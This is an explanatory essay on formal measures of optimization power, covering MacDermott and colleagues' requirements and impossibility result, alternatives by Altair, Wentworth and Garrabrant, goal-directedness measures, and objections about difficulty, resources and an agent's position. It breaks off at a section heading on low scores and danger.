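In *Optimisation Measures*, their August 2023 sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Matt MacDermott and his co-authors give an example in which the action with the higher expected utility scores fewer bits. Three outcomes, with utilities 0, 3 and 4, are equally likely if nothing is done. An action that is certain to bring about the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores log₂(3/2) = 0.58 bits. An even gamble on the other two has an expected utility of 2 but averages 0.79 bits, half of the 1.58 bits for the best outcome. Doing nothing also scores higher than the certain action, with an average of 0.72 bits, although its expected utility is only 2.33.

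Alex Altair had made a related complaint in 2012, in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*. He imagined two optimizers that reach the same utility and have the same share of outcomes better than theirs, and so get the same score. If some of the better outcomes for one optimizer are enormously better, it missed much more, and its result seems less impressive. If the worse outcomes include disasters, its result seems more impressive.

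Yudkowsky's count of plans uses utilities only to rank the plans. Altair and MacDermott's group wanted a score that also depends on how much the plans' utilities differ.

### Six requirements

Claude Shannon's information theory derived a new quantity from probability that had uses of its own, and MacDermott's group hoped to do the same with utility. Let r be the reference distribution, p the distribution of outcomes that an action produces, u the utility function, and E_p(u) the expected utility under p. The group looked for a score M(r, p, u) that meets six formal requirements.

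| Requirement | Condition |
|---|---|
| Continuity | M never jumps as r, p or u changes gradually |
| Invariance under positive scaling | M(r, p, αu) = M(r, p, u) for every α > 0 |
| Invariance under translation | M(r, p, u + β) = M(r, p, u) for every β |
| Zero for unchanged expected utility | M(r, p, u) = 0 whenever E_p(u) = E_r(u) |
| Strict monotonicity | M(r, p, u) > M(r, p′, u) whenever E_p(u) > E_p′(u) |
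| Convex-linearity | M(r, λp + (1 − λ)p′, u) = λM(r, p, u) + (1 − λ)M(r, p′, u) for λ from 0 to 1 |

The two invariances are required because the zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary. Strict monotonicity and the zero condition together make the score positive for gains in expected utility and negative for losses. Convex-linearity means an action's score is the average of the scores of its possible outcomes, just as entropy is the average information content of single outcomes.

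A seventh, informal requirement is that the measure be "interesting and not weird". To be interesting, it should lead to insights that are hard to get from utilities directly, so it shouldn't just be expected utility. It would be weird if, for example, adding an outcome that can't happen greatly changed the score.

Expected optimization power satisfies the two invariances and convex-linearity but fails the other three formal requirements. It fails strict monotonicity in the opening example. It gives 0.72 bits for doing nothing, although an unchanged expected utility should score zero. It is also discontinuous at ties. If the utility of the middle outcome rises gradually from 3 to 4, getting the best outcome for certain scores 1.58 bits until the two outcomes tie, when the score drops to 0.58.

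### Why only expected utility is left

Proposition 1 of *Optimisation Measures* states that only expected utility, measured from some zero and in some unit, satisfies all six formal requirements. The short proof assumes that the best outcome, b, is strictly better than the worst, w.

1. Any action's distribution is a mixture of certainties. If f(x) is the score for getting x for certain, repeated use of convex-linearity gives M(r, p, u) = Σ p(x)f(x).

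2. Two actions with the same expected utility must have the same score. Suppose that A and B have the same expected utility but A scores higher. Mixing a small chance of b into B raises B's expected utility above A's, so by strict monotonicity the mixture scores more than A. As that chance shrinks to nothing, the mixture's score returns to B's by continuity, so B can't score less than A after all. (If both already have the highest possible expected utility, mixing a small chance of w into A leads to the same conclusion.)

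3. An outcome x has the same expected utility as a gamble that gives b with probability t = (u(x) − u(w)) / (u(b) − u(w)) and w otherwise. Step 2 then gives f(x) = t·f(b) + (1 − t)·f(w). With utilities 0, 3 and 4, for instance, t is 3/4 for the middle outcome, so its score must lie three quarters of the way from the worst outcome's score to the best one's. This makes f a straight-line function of utility, f(x) = s·u(x) + c. The slope s is positive because b must score more than w.

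4. Doing nothing must score zero, so c = −s·E_r(u). Substituting this gives

M(r, p, u) = s × (E_p(u) − E_r(u)).

5. By the two invariances, shifting all utilities leaves s unchanged, and doubling them halves it. The value of s may depend on r and u but not on p.

Conversely, any score of this form meets all six requirements if s is positive, varies continuously and behaves as in step 5. MacDermott and colleagues replace steps 2 and 3 with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, under which two utility functions that rank all gambles in the same order can differ only in their zero point and unit.

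The proof needs the assumption that b is better than w, because the requirements contradict each other if u can be constant. If we shrink all the utilities toward zero, invariance under scaling keeps the score the same. In the limit, every outcome has the same utility, so the score must be zero. By continuity, the score for the original utilities must also be zero, whatever the action, which violates strict monotonicity. Excluding agents that are indifferent to everything is harmless, but the post's statement doesn't exclude them.

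The result rules out any measure that resembles the original bits. With eight equally likely states and utilities from 0 to 7, the step from X6 to X7 must add exactly as much as the step from X0 to X1. In the original measure, the first step adds one bit and the second about a fifth of a bit. In the opening example, the certain 3 is 2/3 above the reference average and the gamble is 1/3 below it. Any measure that meets the six requirements must therefore give the certain 3 a positive score twice the size of the gamble's negative score.

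The post illustrates the permitted form with

M(r, p, u) = (E_p(u) − E_r(u)) / (u(x₁) − u(x₂)),

where x₁ and x₂ are two outcomes fixed in advance. This works only if x₁ is better than x₂. If x₁ is worth 4 and x₂ is worth 0, the certain 3 scores 0.17 and the gamble −0.08. If they are the other way round, the signs flip and the worse action gets the higher score. Since the two outcomes are fixed before anyone knows the utilities, some utility functions will put them in the wrong order. Taking the absolute value of the denominator repairs the signs, but if the two outcomes tie, every improvement still scores infinity. Dividing by the gap between the best and worst outcomes always works, but it is weird in the group's sense. Adding an impossible outcome worth −96 would cut the certain 3 from 0.17 to 0.007.

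A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* had already recommended giving up bits if the measure is to take account of utilities, and proposed two scores of the permitted form. The first divides the gain in expected utility by the standard deviation of utility under the reference distribution, which gives 0.39 for the certain 3. The second divides the gain by the largest possible gain, which gives 0.40. An impossible disaster changes neither score. The commenter thought the first would suit weak optimizers, for which the whole distribution matters, and the second would suit strong ones, which get close to the maximum.

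MacDermott's group call their result "moderately strong evidence" that no measure can both meet the formal requirements and be interesting, since some subtle choice of s might still be useful. The evidence seems stronger for comparisons of actions under one goal and one baseline, because s is then the same for every action and can't affect which action scores higher or by what ratio. It matters only in comparisons between different goals or baselines.

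Another commenter on the first post doubted that such comparisons make sense. Suppose two agents are identical except that one has an easy goal and the other an impossible one. It isn't clear whether a good measure should rate them equally, because only their goals differ, or rate the successful one higher. The commenter concluded that utilities should be used only to compare agents with the same utility function, where the choice of unit doesn't matter, so the measure needn't be invariant to it. The reply was that the agent with the easy goal probably does have more optimization power, and that unfair comparisons between goals don't justify a score that changes when the same goal is written in different units.

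### Should a harder result score more?

Anyone who wants more than expected utility has to drop one of the requirements. One commenter on *Optimisation Measures* questioned both strict monotonicity and the zero condition. Someone trying to maximize expected income might get a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job brings in more money, strict monotonicity requires it to score higher, but the commenter saw no reason to assume that the robbery takes less optimization power.

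The reply accepted that a measure of difficulty would be reasonable, but gave two reasons for measuring desirability. People may want to give credit only for useful optimization, so a difficult robbery that brings in little may not impress them. How good a result someone achieves may also roughly indicate how many options they had, whereas its difficulty does not, since people don't usually aim for difficulty.

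The original measure doesn't reward difficulty either. If only income counts, a robbery that brings in less than the job has at least as large a tail fraction, however hard the robbery was. Dropping strict monotonicity therefore isn't enough to produce a measure of difficulty.

### Weighting the tail by utility

The first post by MacDermott's group tried to keep the tail fraction and put utilities into it. It asks what share of the reference distribution's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as x, with utility counted from the worst outcome w. The score of x is the base-two logarithm of one over that share:

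log₂ [ Σ r(y)(u(y) − u(w)) / Σ* r(y)(u(y) − u(w)) ],

where the upper sum covers all outcomes and Σ* covers only those at least as good as x.

With utilities 0, 3 and 4, the best outcome supplies 4/7 of the total, so it scores 0.81 bits. The middle and best outcomes together supply the whole total, so the action that guarantees utility 3 scores 0. The gamble averages 0.40 bits, so the score still wrongly ranks it above the certain option. Like expected optimization power, this score fails continuity, strict monotonicity and the zero condition.

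This formula also fails in the case that motivated it. The group wanted the second-best of three outcomes to score more when it is almost as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. But the second-best outcome always scores zero, because it beats only the worst outcome, which has no weight.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* rejects the formula for a different reason. The post states that adding an impossible outcome with a very low utility can make the score arbitrarily small, since almost all the utility then comes from avoiding that outcome, which was guaranteed anyway. The formula actually does the opposite. If we add an outcome with utility −L and a reference probability of zero, the share for the certain 3 becomes

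(7 + 2L) / (7 + 3L).

This is 1 when L is 0, 3/4 when L is 7, and close to 2/3 when L is very large, so the score rises from 0 to 0.42 and then toward 0.58 bits, which is the ordinary optimization power. When L is very large, every real outcome is about L better than the worst one, so the differences between their utilities hardly matter and the score depends almost entirely on their probabilities. As the group objected, the score depends on an outcome that can't happen, but that outcome raises the score instead of lowering it.

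A commenter proposed counting utility from the status quo instead of from the worst outcome. One of the post's authors replied that this would mean dividing by zero. If the status quo is the average under the reference distribution, the gains and losses in the upper sum cancel exactly.

### Dividing by the utility already expected

Altair's 2012 proposal treats expected utility as something that changes over time. If EU is the expected utility at a given moment and EU′ is its rate of change, then optimization power is

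EU′ / |EU|.

He wanted the sign of the score to match the sign of the change. He also wanted constant optimization power to produce exponential growth in expected utility, because he thought it natural for optimizers to improve themselves and get increasing returns. With EU′ alone, constant optimization power would produce only linear growth. Dividing by EU without the absolute value would give a positive score when expected utility is negative and still falling. He used the absolute value for lack of a better idea and thought it looked ad hoc.

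The score depends on where zero is on the utility scale. If expected utility is 100 and rises by 1 a day, the score is 1% a day. If we subtract 90 from every utility, which changes nobody's preferences, the score becomes 10% a day, and if we subtract 100, it is infinite. Altair noticed this and suggested that utility might have a natural zero. An optimizer with no resources can't do anything, so having none could count as zero. On this view, an optimizer that approaches zero from above is running out of the means to achieve anything.

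One commenter replied that this confuses the utility of the present state with the resources available for improving later ones. The same commenter saw some merit in setting zero at the utility expected if the agent didn't exist. However, that doesn't work in the version of the formula that MacDermott's group analysed,

(E_p(u) − E_r(u)) / |E_r(u)|.

If r describes the world without the agent, the denominator is then always zero. With any other fixed zero point, this version is not invariant under translation. It meets the other requirements except where E_r(u) is zero, because every improvement there scores infinity, however large or small.

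The commenter who questioned Altair's natural zero preferred to use EU′ alone, because they thought exponential growth in utility should require growing optimization power. Another commenter suggested subtracting the average expected utility of all the agent's options from that of the chosen option, then dividing by the standard deviation across the options. The result doesn't depend on the utility function's zero or unit.

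A later post, *What is optimization power, formally?*, called Altair's attempt promising but inconclusive. A commenter proposed measuring regret, the difference or ratio between the payoff of the best possible strategy and that of the strategy used. In the opening example, the certain 3 has a regret of 1 and the gamble a regret of 2. The difference changes with the unit of utility, and the ratio changes with where zero is set. Dividing the difference by the largest possible gain over the reference distribution removes both problems, but gives 0.6 for the certain 3, which is just one minus the 0.40 found above.

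### Utility as the length of a description

An efficient code gives short descriptions to likely states and long ones to unlikely states. John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) uses such codes to express goals. Suppose a code gives short descriptions to worlds that contain a house and long ones to worlds with piles of lumber. Turning the lumber into a house then shortens the description of the world.

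Any utility function on a finite list of outcomes defines a code of this kind. We treat each outcome x as if its probability were proportional to 2^u(x), so its description takes log₂(Σ 2^u(y)) − u(x) bits. For utilities 0, 3 and 4, the sum is 1 + 8 + 16 = 25, and the descriptions take 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits respectively. Maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing the average description length.

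These bits just measure utility, because each unit of utility shortens the description by exactly one bit. Getting 3 for certain saves 0.67 bits compared with the reference average, which is its gain in expected utility. If we write the same preferences as 0, 6 and 8, the same outcome saves 1.33 bits. The saving is therefore not invariant under positive scaling when used as a score, though it meets the other five requirements. MacDermott's group raised this objection, and Wentworth notes that each utility function corresponds to a family of codes, one for every positive multiple of the utilities.

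The same freedom appears in an earlier derivation that goes from probability to utility. In *A conversion between utility and information*, Ortega and Braun require a reward to be a real number, to add up over joint events, and to be higher for more probable events. The reward for two events together is the first event's reward plus the second's reward given the first, so two coffees need not be worth twice as much as one. They prove that the reward must equal k times the logarithm of the event's probability, where k is any positive constant and only sets the unit.

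Wentworth argued in the comments that compression, unlike utility, gives a meaningful way to call a change large or small. A commenter had imagined a world with 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and someone who dislikes a randomly chosen quarter of them. Specifying one of the states this person likes takes 99.58 bits instead of 100, so even guaranteeing a state they like hardly compresses the world. Wentworth considered this a strength, because a target that covers three quarters of the states is easy to hit.

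The 0.42 bits saved here are meaningful, but they are the ordinary optimization power of reaching any liked state, log₂(4/3), and would be the same whether a liked state were worth 1 more than a disliked one or 1,000 more. In Wentworth's code, the lengths for a liked and a disliked state would differ by 1 bit or 1,000 bits, depending on how someone chose to write the utilities.

### The least disturbance that would do as well

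Scott Garrabrant's proposal, presented in *Optimisation Measures*, gives up convex-linearity. It starts from a measure of how much an action disturbs the world, regardless of anyone's preferences. It then credits the action only with the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least as much expected utility.

The post uses relative entropy as the measure of disturbance. For an action that raises expected utility, the score is the smallest value of

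D(r‖q) = Σ r(x) log₂(r(x)/q(x))

over all distributions q with E_q(u) ≥ E_p(u).

Suppose one side of a fair coin is better, and an action raises its chance to 75%. No smaller change would do as well, so the score is ½ log₂(0.5/0.75) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.25) = −0.29 + 0.5 = 0.21 bits. In the opening example, the smallest change that matches the expected utility of the certain 3 gives the outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4 probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The score is therefore only 0.14 bits.

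If an action lowers expected utility, its score is minus the smallest D(p‖q) needed to reach a distribution as good as the reference distribution. For the gamble on 0 and 4, shifting the odds from 50–50 to 5/12 and 7/12 is enough, which gives −0.02 bits. This puts the two actions in the right order, but convex-linearity would require the certain 3 to score exactly twice the size of the gamble's loss, and it doesn't.

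Making the coin certain to land on its better side gives an infinite score. This happens because D(r‖q) weights each outcome by its reference probability, and the reference distribution gives the worse side a 50% chance that q has removed entirely. The relative entropy used earlier for best-of-n selection weights outcomes by their new probabilities instead:

D(q‖r) = Σ q(x) log₂(q(x)/r(x)).

D(q‖r) gives the coin 0.19 bits at 75% and 1 bit at certainty, where it matches the original measure. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that, in a language model, D(q‖r) penalizes putting a lot of probability where the reference has little, while D(r‖q) penalizes putting little where the reference has a lot.

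With more than two outcomes, you get the distribution that minimizes D(q‖r) by multiplying each reference probability by e^(λu(x)) and rescaling so that the total is 1. You increase λ from zero until the expected utility is high enough. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives the relative entropy of such a distribution as λE_q(u) − ln Z nats, where Z is the total before rescaling. For the certain 3, λ is 0.275 and ln Z is 0.739, which gives 0.085 nats, or 0.12 bits.

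Both forms respond to the sizes of utilities, as Stuart Armstrong's example required. The table shows scores for two actions when there are eight equally likely states. One action gets X6 for certain, and the other is an even gamble between X4 and X7. Expected optimization power is 2 bits for both actions in every row.

| Utilities of X0 to X7 | Certain X6, by D(r‖q) | Gamble, by D(r‖q) | Certain X6, by D(q‖r) | Gamble, by D(q‖r) |
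|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 1.07 | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0.60 |
| The same, but X7 is worth ten trillion | −0.19 | 0.46 | −0.19 | 0.60 |
| X7 is worth ten trillion, and X6 one less | 31.9 | 0.19 | 2.0 | 0.21 |

In the middle row, X6 is worse than doing nothing, which has one chance in eight of the ten trillion. For the loss in the D(q‖r) column, the table follows a suggestion in one of the post's footnotes and counts the least disturbance of the reference distribution that would do as badly. (The formula printed in the footnote is always zero, because it compares q with the reference distribution where it should compare it with the action's result.)

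The last row reaches 31.9 bits because q, to match X6, has to keep the total chance of the six poor states below about one in ten trillion, and D(r‖q) grows without limit as that chance approaches zero. D(q‖r) gives about 2 bits because only two of the eight states are good enough. If an action is certain to produce the single best outcome, D(q‖r) equals the ordinary optimization power. For any other certain outcome, it is never greater, because restricting the reference distribution r to outcomes at least as good always does well enough, and the result diverges from r by exactly the ordinary optimization power.

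D(q‖r) also has drawbacks. Like the original measure, it is discontinuous at ties. With utilities from 0 to 7, an action that makes X7 certain scores 3 bits while the utility of X6 rises toward 7, then 2 bits when they tie. D(r‖q) gives that action an infinite score throughout. D(q‖r) is also infinite when an action creates a possibility that the reference distribution rules out. If a room is certain to stay untidy without the robot, a robot with an even chance of tidying it scores 1 bit by D(r‖q) and infinity by D(q‖r). D(q‖r) seems the better choice for figures comparable with ordinary optimization power, as long as the reference distribution gives every outcome some chance.

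MacDermott's group thought the most interesting next step would be to study sequences of optimization events, perhaps by requiring scores to add up over independent ones. Measured by D(q‖r), Garrabrant's score adds up only in special cases. Suppose heads is equally valuable on each of two fair coins, and an action raises one coin's chance of heads to 75%. That coin alone scores 0.19 bits, but the pair scores only 0.09, because raising both coins to 62.5% would have given the same expected utility with less disturbance. If the action raises both coins to 75%, the scores do add, to 0.38 bits.

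### Later attempts

The group stopped there and listed reasons the project might be misguided. Utility functions might already be the right way to describe optimization, or, as Altair believes, orderings might be. They also suspected that the analogy with information theory put form over substance, and that a search like theirs should start from a clear use. Several later measures start from a clear use.

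In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how far a system's behaviour looks like the pursuit of a goal. For each level of expected utility the system could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it. The score is how much better the best-fitting of these policies predicts the system's behaviour than a policy that chooses at random does. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and cheese is on one side. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits, and one that always does scores 1 bit.

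For a single decision, this is Garrabrant's measure in the D(q‖r) form, with equally likely actions as the reference distribution. The best-fitting policy is the one closest to random choice that has the same expected utility as the system. The measure is unsigned, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues note that making the score negative whenever the system does worse than random would fix this.

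The 2024 method also deals with the unit problem in Wentworth's code. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suspected that real systems choose better options more often but don't always choose the best, which would make the scale of their utilities meaningful. Someone asked in reply where that scale would come from. The 2024 method gets it from behaviour, by fitting how strongly the policy favours better options. Doubling all the utilities halves the fitted strength and leaves the score unchanged.

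*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) returns to expected utility with a chosen zero and unit. A score of 0 means the model does no better than random on a task, and 1 means it does as well as its capabilities allow. In one task, the model has to measure blocks and build a tower from them. If its towers average 24 in height, where random building would average 10 and full use of its abilities would average 30, it scores 0.7. Because the unit depends on the model's own abilities, a model that measures badly can score 1 with shorter towers than those of a more capable model that scores 0.7. The score is deliberately not strictly monotonic across models, so that it separates effort from ability.

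*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) treats optimizing power as an input instead of something to calculate. It defines an optimizer as a rule that takes a power k, a value function and a starting distribution, and returns a new distribution. At k = 0 the distribution stays the same. As k increases, the expected value never falls, and as k goes to infinity, the probability concentrates on the best outcomes.

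These conditions don't give k a fixed scale. One example from Cross and colleagues multiplies each starting probability by e^(k × value) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the two sides of a fair coin have values 0 and 1, this raises the probability of the better side to 75% at k = 1.10. If the values are 0 and 2, it does so at k = 0.55. Another of their optimizers picks the best outcome for every k above zero. The same k can therefore mean different amounts of optimization for different optimizers, or for the same goal written in different ways. In one part of the paper, they fix the unit by requiring values to run from 0 to 1.

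Garrabrant's measure can convert k into bits without that choice. Among distributions with the same expected value, the one produced by multiplying and rescaling has the smallest D(q‖r), so moving the coin to 75% scores 0.19 bits whether k is 1.10 or 0.55.

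## What the bits leave out: difficulty, resources and danger

A score of 1,000 bits doesn't necessarily mean that the process behind a result is powerful. The score depends only on how rare outcomes at least as good are in the reference distribution, and some very rare outcomes are easy to reach.

### Rare targets that are easy to hit

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the comments on *Optimization* that a tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if the space is smooth and slopes toward the best point. A larger target in a smaller space, he argued, can be practically impossible to find if the space has little structure or its structure leads a search the wrong way.

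Another commenter, Phil Goetz, suggested the problem of finding the point closest to zero. For instance, suppose each point has 100 coordinates, and each coordinate is a whole number from −512 to 511. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ points and only one is at zero, so finding it scores 1,000 bits. A program can find it by changing one coordinate by one step at a time and keeping every change that brings it closer. This takes at most about 51,000 checks, and a cheap computer can do them in well under a second. With 200 coordinates, the score is 2,000 bits and the work only doubles.

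Suppose a program has to guess an 80-bit password, and every wrong guess is equally bad. Success scores only 80 bits, but would take about 19 million years on average at a billion guesses a second.

Misleading structure can make a single bit harder to gain than all the others together. Suppose a process ranks strings of 1,000 bits by how many 1s they contain, except that one arbitrary string ranks above all the rest. A program that flips one bit at a time and keeps the improvements will almost certainly end at the string of all 1s after about 1,000 checks. That string scores 999 bits because only one string is better, but finding the better one to gain the last bit would take about 2⁹⁹⁹ guesses.

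The philosopher Toby Ord objected along the same lines in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, with two tasks. In one, a program has to output ten million identical bits. Only two strings qualify, all 0s and all 1s, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the other, the program has to output ten million bits that make a nice-sounding song when played as an MP3 file. Many more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits (9,000,000 if there were 2^1,000,000 acceptable songs). Yet Ord thought the song was much harder, since a few lines of code can produce a uniform string almost instantly.

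Yudkowsky returned to the example in his post *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (29 October 2008) and added a string that encodes the solution to a large travelling-salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest round trip through many cities. If only two strings are acceptable, producing one of them scores exactly as many bits as producing a uniform string of the same length.

A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* compared two tasks that can have the same odds of random success. In subtraction, a program is given x and z and must find y so that x + y = z. In Boolean satisfiability, it is given a logical formula and must set each variable to "true" or "false" so that the formula comes out true. If y can be any number of up to 1,000 binary digits, and the formula has 1,000 variables and only one solution, solving either task scores 1,000 bits. Subtraction takes a moment,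 but nobody knew of a fast method for satisfiability in general when the commenter wrote in 2012. The commenter concluded that a definition isn't very useful if it rates a calculator program as highly as a device that could solve every problem whose answers are quick to check.

### Difficulty, optimization and intelligence

Yudkowsky replied to Legg that people should distinguish difficulty, optimization power and intelligence. A problem's difficulty is how much mental effort it seems to need. Optimization power is what a process exerts in solving it, whether or not anyone finds the problem hard. Intelligence is efficiency, which he proposed to measure by dividing optimization power by the resources used, though he admitted the division was "handwaving".

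Difficulty, he argued, depends on who is trying to solve the problem. A far better programmer than any human might find writing Deep Blue as easy as computing the Fibonacci sequence. That programmer would give Deep Blue little credit, but Deep Blue would play chess just as well. The Newton–Raphson method, which uses the slope of a curve to find where the curve crosses zero, was once a brilliant innovation and now looks routine.

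Yudkowsky also separated the work of writing a program from the work the program does. Deep Blue was still optimizing when its programmers only had to press a button. He therefore compared Deep Blue with Kasparov, and its programmers with natural selection, since the programmers and natural selection had each produced a chess player. He also gave the example of a heartbeat, which the body regulates without conscious effort, although part of the brainstem and many networks of genes constantly work on it.

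He pointed out in October that a program can now play checkers provably correctly from the opening position, so if a known method meant that no optimization was taking place, playing checkers would require none. He regards that program as the most powerful optimizer possible for the game, though perhaps not the most efficient.

He gave Ord a similar answer. The uniform string seems easy because a short program for it comes to mind without apparent effort. A less capable mind might struggle over every bit, while some other mind might find it very easy to sing MP3 files. Moreover, if a solver could only try random strings and ask a sealed tester whether each was acceptable, the uniform string would be the harder task, because fewer strings would pass. (Yudkowsky calls it the "alternating-bits problem", which is a slip, but there are also exactly two alternating strings.)

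A commenter accepted the last point only for a tester that answers "good" or "bad". If the tester gives a grade, the uniform string is much easier to find than the song. For example, if the grade is the number of identical bits at the start of the string, a program can correct one bit at a time and finish within ten million tries. With only "good" or "bad" as answers, random guessing would take about 2^9,999,999 tries on average.

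Legg also objected that a very simple algorithm running on modest hardware gets an enormous score on problems like Goetz's. Yudkowsky had offered the number as a way "to quantify the power of a mind", so Legg thought that anything with a very high score should be a powerful mind. Legg said in another discussion that not all optimization processes are worthy of the name "mind".

Legg seems right about minds. No sensible ranking of them would put the program that finds zero near the top, and Yudkowsky doesn't argue otherwise in his later posts. In October he told Robin Hanson that he didn't equate intelligence with a number of bits in an arbitrary domain. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, he says that a definition shouldn't give a high rating to anything that couldn't build a wooden wagon even if it wanted to and had hands, a test the program that finds zero would fail.

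Yudkowsky is right that a score can be correct without measuring difficulty, but he goes too far when he writes that there is "no absolute easiness" apart from random selection. The difficulty of a single problem does depend on the solver, because a program that already contains the answer to a particular formula can solve it instantly. But for a whole class of problems, difficulty depends much less on the solver. Any ordinary computer, for example, can subtract two numbers in a number of steps roughly proportional to their length.

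He handles difficulty by asking how easy it is to find an algorithm that searches the space. This doesn't separate satisfiability from subtraction, because a program that tries every combination of "true" and "false" is only a few lines long and always succeeds eventually. The measure also has to count running time, as one of Vanessa Kosoy's versions of the plan count does.

### When bits do track difficulty

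Legg said that only a strong believer in the no-free-lunch theorem could deny his objection. According to this theorem, all search methods do equally well on average across every possible assignment of values to outcomes. If k of N outcomes are good enough and their positions are completely random, any method that never checks the same outcome twice needs (N + 1)/(k + 1) checks on average to find one. With 1,024 outcomes, that is about 513 checks for a single target and 64 for any of 15 targets. The scores are 10 and 6.1 bits, so each extra bit roughly doubles the work. The password problem is random in this way, but most problems people care about have some structure.

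One commenter, Andy, suggested converting hard spaces into easy ones so that the sizes of their targets could be compared fairly. Legg replied that this is always possible, since one can list the outcomes from best to worst and pick the first. But making that list requires solving the problem, so the converted version no longer tests the optimizer.

Another approach scores an optimizer on many spaces. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a program that climbs whatever hill it is on and another that can find the highest peak in a mountain range. Both reach the top of a single hill and get the same score, but the first often gets stuck on a lower peak in a range, so its average over many landscapes is worse. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter likewise define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their formal version, a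 random program specifies the environment and the rewards, and the agent's rating is its average reward. Nobody can compute this rating exactly, and it depends on how likely each environment is.

The original measure can reflect difficulty if it uses a more capable baseline. Yudkowsky hints at this when he compares the order of a search to a reference distribution. People who have lost their keys look first in the most likely places, and these places get most of the weight. If a coat pocket has half the weight, finding the keys there scores 1 bit, whereas it would score 6 bits if 64 possible places were weighted equally.

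For the two tasks with 1,000-bit scores, suppose the stand-in is a computer that can do arithmetic and otherwise has time for a billion random guesses. It always gets the subtraction right, so a correct answer scores 0 bits. Its chance of satisfying the formula is about a billion in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so a solution scores about 970 bits. Yudkowsky objects that baselines like this bring the observer's own intelligence into the problem. They do, but anyone who wants the score to reflect difficulty has to say what counts as easy.

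### Time and position

Tim Tyler pointed out in September 2008 that if the measure ignores time and resources, the "best" algorithm is usually exhaustive search, which tries every possibility. It eventually finds the best outcome in any finite space, so it gets the highest possible score.

Tyler and Stuart Armstrong argued about this in 2012, in the comments on *How to measure optimisation power*. Tyler saw no point in a measure that gives a top score to a "brain-dead algorithm". Armstrong replied that the measure already takes account of time, because it scores what the system achieves. If someone will smash an AI unless it produces something within a year, and the AI spends that year on an exhaustive search it doesn't finish, it scores zero. Tyler largely accepted this but said that the limits then have to be stated, because ten minutes of exhaustive search and ten years of it would get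 different scores. Armstrong agreed that an algorithm has no score in the abstract, and said that the score belongs to the whole system, including the agent, its code, its hardware and the power available to it.

A deadline makes the score much more informative. Suppose a machine checks a billion points a second in random order and reports the best one so far. It averages about 40 bits after ten minutes and about 59 bits after ten years, by the formula for best-of-n selection. The program that moves one step at a time gets 1,000 bits in under a second on the problem of finding zero.

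If the score belongs to the whole system, it also reflects the system's position in the world. Armstrong accepted that an idiot king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant, and that a naive search spread across the internet has more than a much better program on Colossus, a code-breaking computer from the Second World War. Suppose the king and the peasant both want the kingdom to have the largest possible harvest. The king chooses a mediocre decree, but without him a harvest at least as large as the one it produces would occur only one year in 4,096, so he scores 12 bits. The peasant finds the best possible way to farm one field, but this hardly affects the kingdom's total, so in an average year she scores about 1 bit.

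Armstrong didn't see this as a drawback, because he was interested in the power a system has in its real setting, not in a different one. One commenter disagreed, arguing that a useful concept of optimization power should leave out the rest of the environment. The commenter granted that only optimizers with actual power are dangerous, but thought it would be clearer to call an optimizer potentially dangerous and then specify the settings in which it would be.

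Hanson asked in 2008 what distinguishes intelligence, as Yudkowsky defined it, from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. More recently, *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* argues that power in the real world comes mostly from the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. A US president, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate. A score based on what the president achieves would credit one person with the work of everyone who cooperates, and Armstrong's whole system would have to include them.

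An agent's optimization power depends on its circumstances as well as its intelligence. A commenter called Nominull objected that, on Yudkowsky's account, amputating a man's limbs would immediately make him less intelligent. Yudkowsky replied that the man would lose optimization power but not intelligence, and that if he could still shape the world as he wanted, he must be very intelligent. Another commenter imagined a vastly intelligent AI with sensors and a power supply but no way of affecting anything outside itself. Such an AI would score no better than chance on Yudkowsky's measure.

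Counting plans instead of outcomes removes part of this effect, provided that only plans open to the agent are counted. If the king's decree ranks 512th out of 1,024 possible decrees, his choice scores 1 bit. If the peasant's method is the best of 1,024, hers scores 10 bits. In a 2012 discussion of a related measure, one commenter proposed counting only the signals that could leave a person's brain, so that paralysis or a prison cell wouldn't lower the score. Another pointed out that paralysis would then still affect the score if it came from an injured brain, but not if the same paralysis came from an injured nerve.

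Knowledge is harder to separate from ability. In a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, Rolf Nelson imagined that someone tells the village idiot the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The village idiot would then have far more optimization power than Einstein, although nobody would call him more intelligent. His advantage comes from being able to think of a useful action that doesn't occur to Einstein, not from social status or physical strength. Counting plans doesn't help, because typing the password is an excellent plan that both men could carry out.

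dr s (2023), in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, shows that there is no limit to this effect. The proof uses a simplified world that consists of a tape of bits, with a rule that compares the first bits of an agent's action with what the agent has observed. For example, suppose an action that begins with the right bit sets 1,000 other bits exactly as the agent wants, and any other action leaves them random. An agent that has to guess averages about 500 bits. One that has seen the right bit always scores 1,000, so a single bit of information is worth about 500 bits of optimization.

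Giving the stand-in the same information removes this advantage. Compared with an ordinary person who also knows the password, the village idiot scores about 0 bits for getting into the account. But the observer has to know what the village idiot was told, and an observer can seldom know this about an unfamiliar mind.

### Low scores and danger

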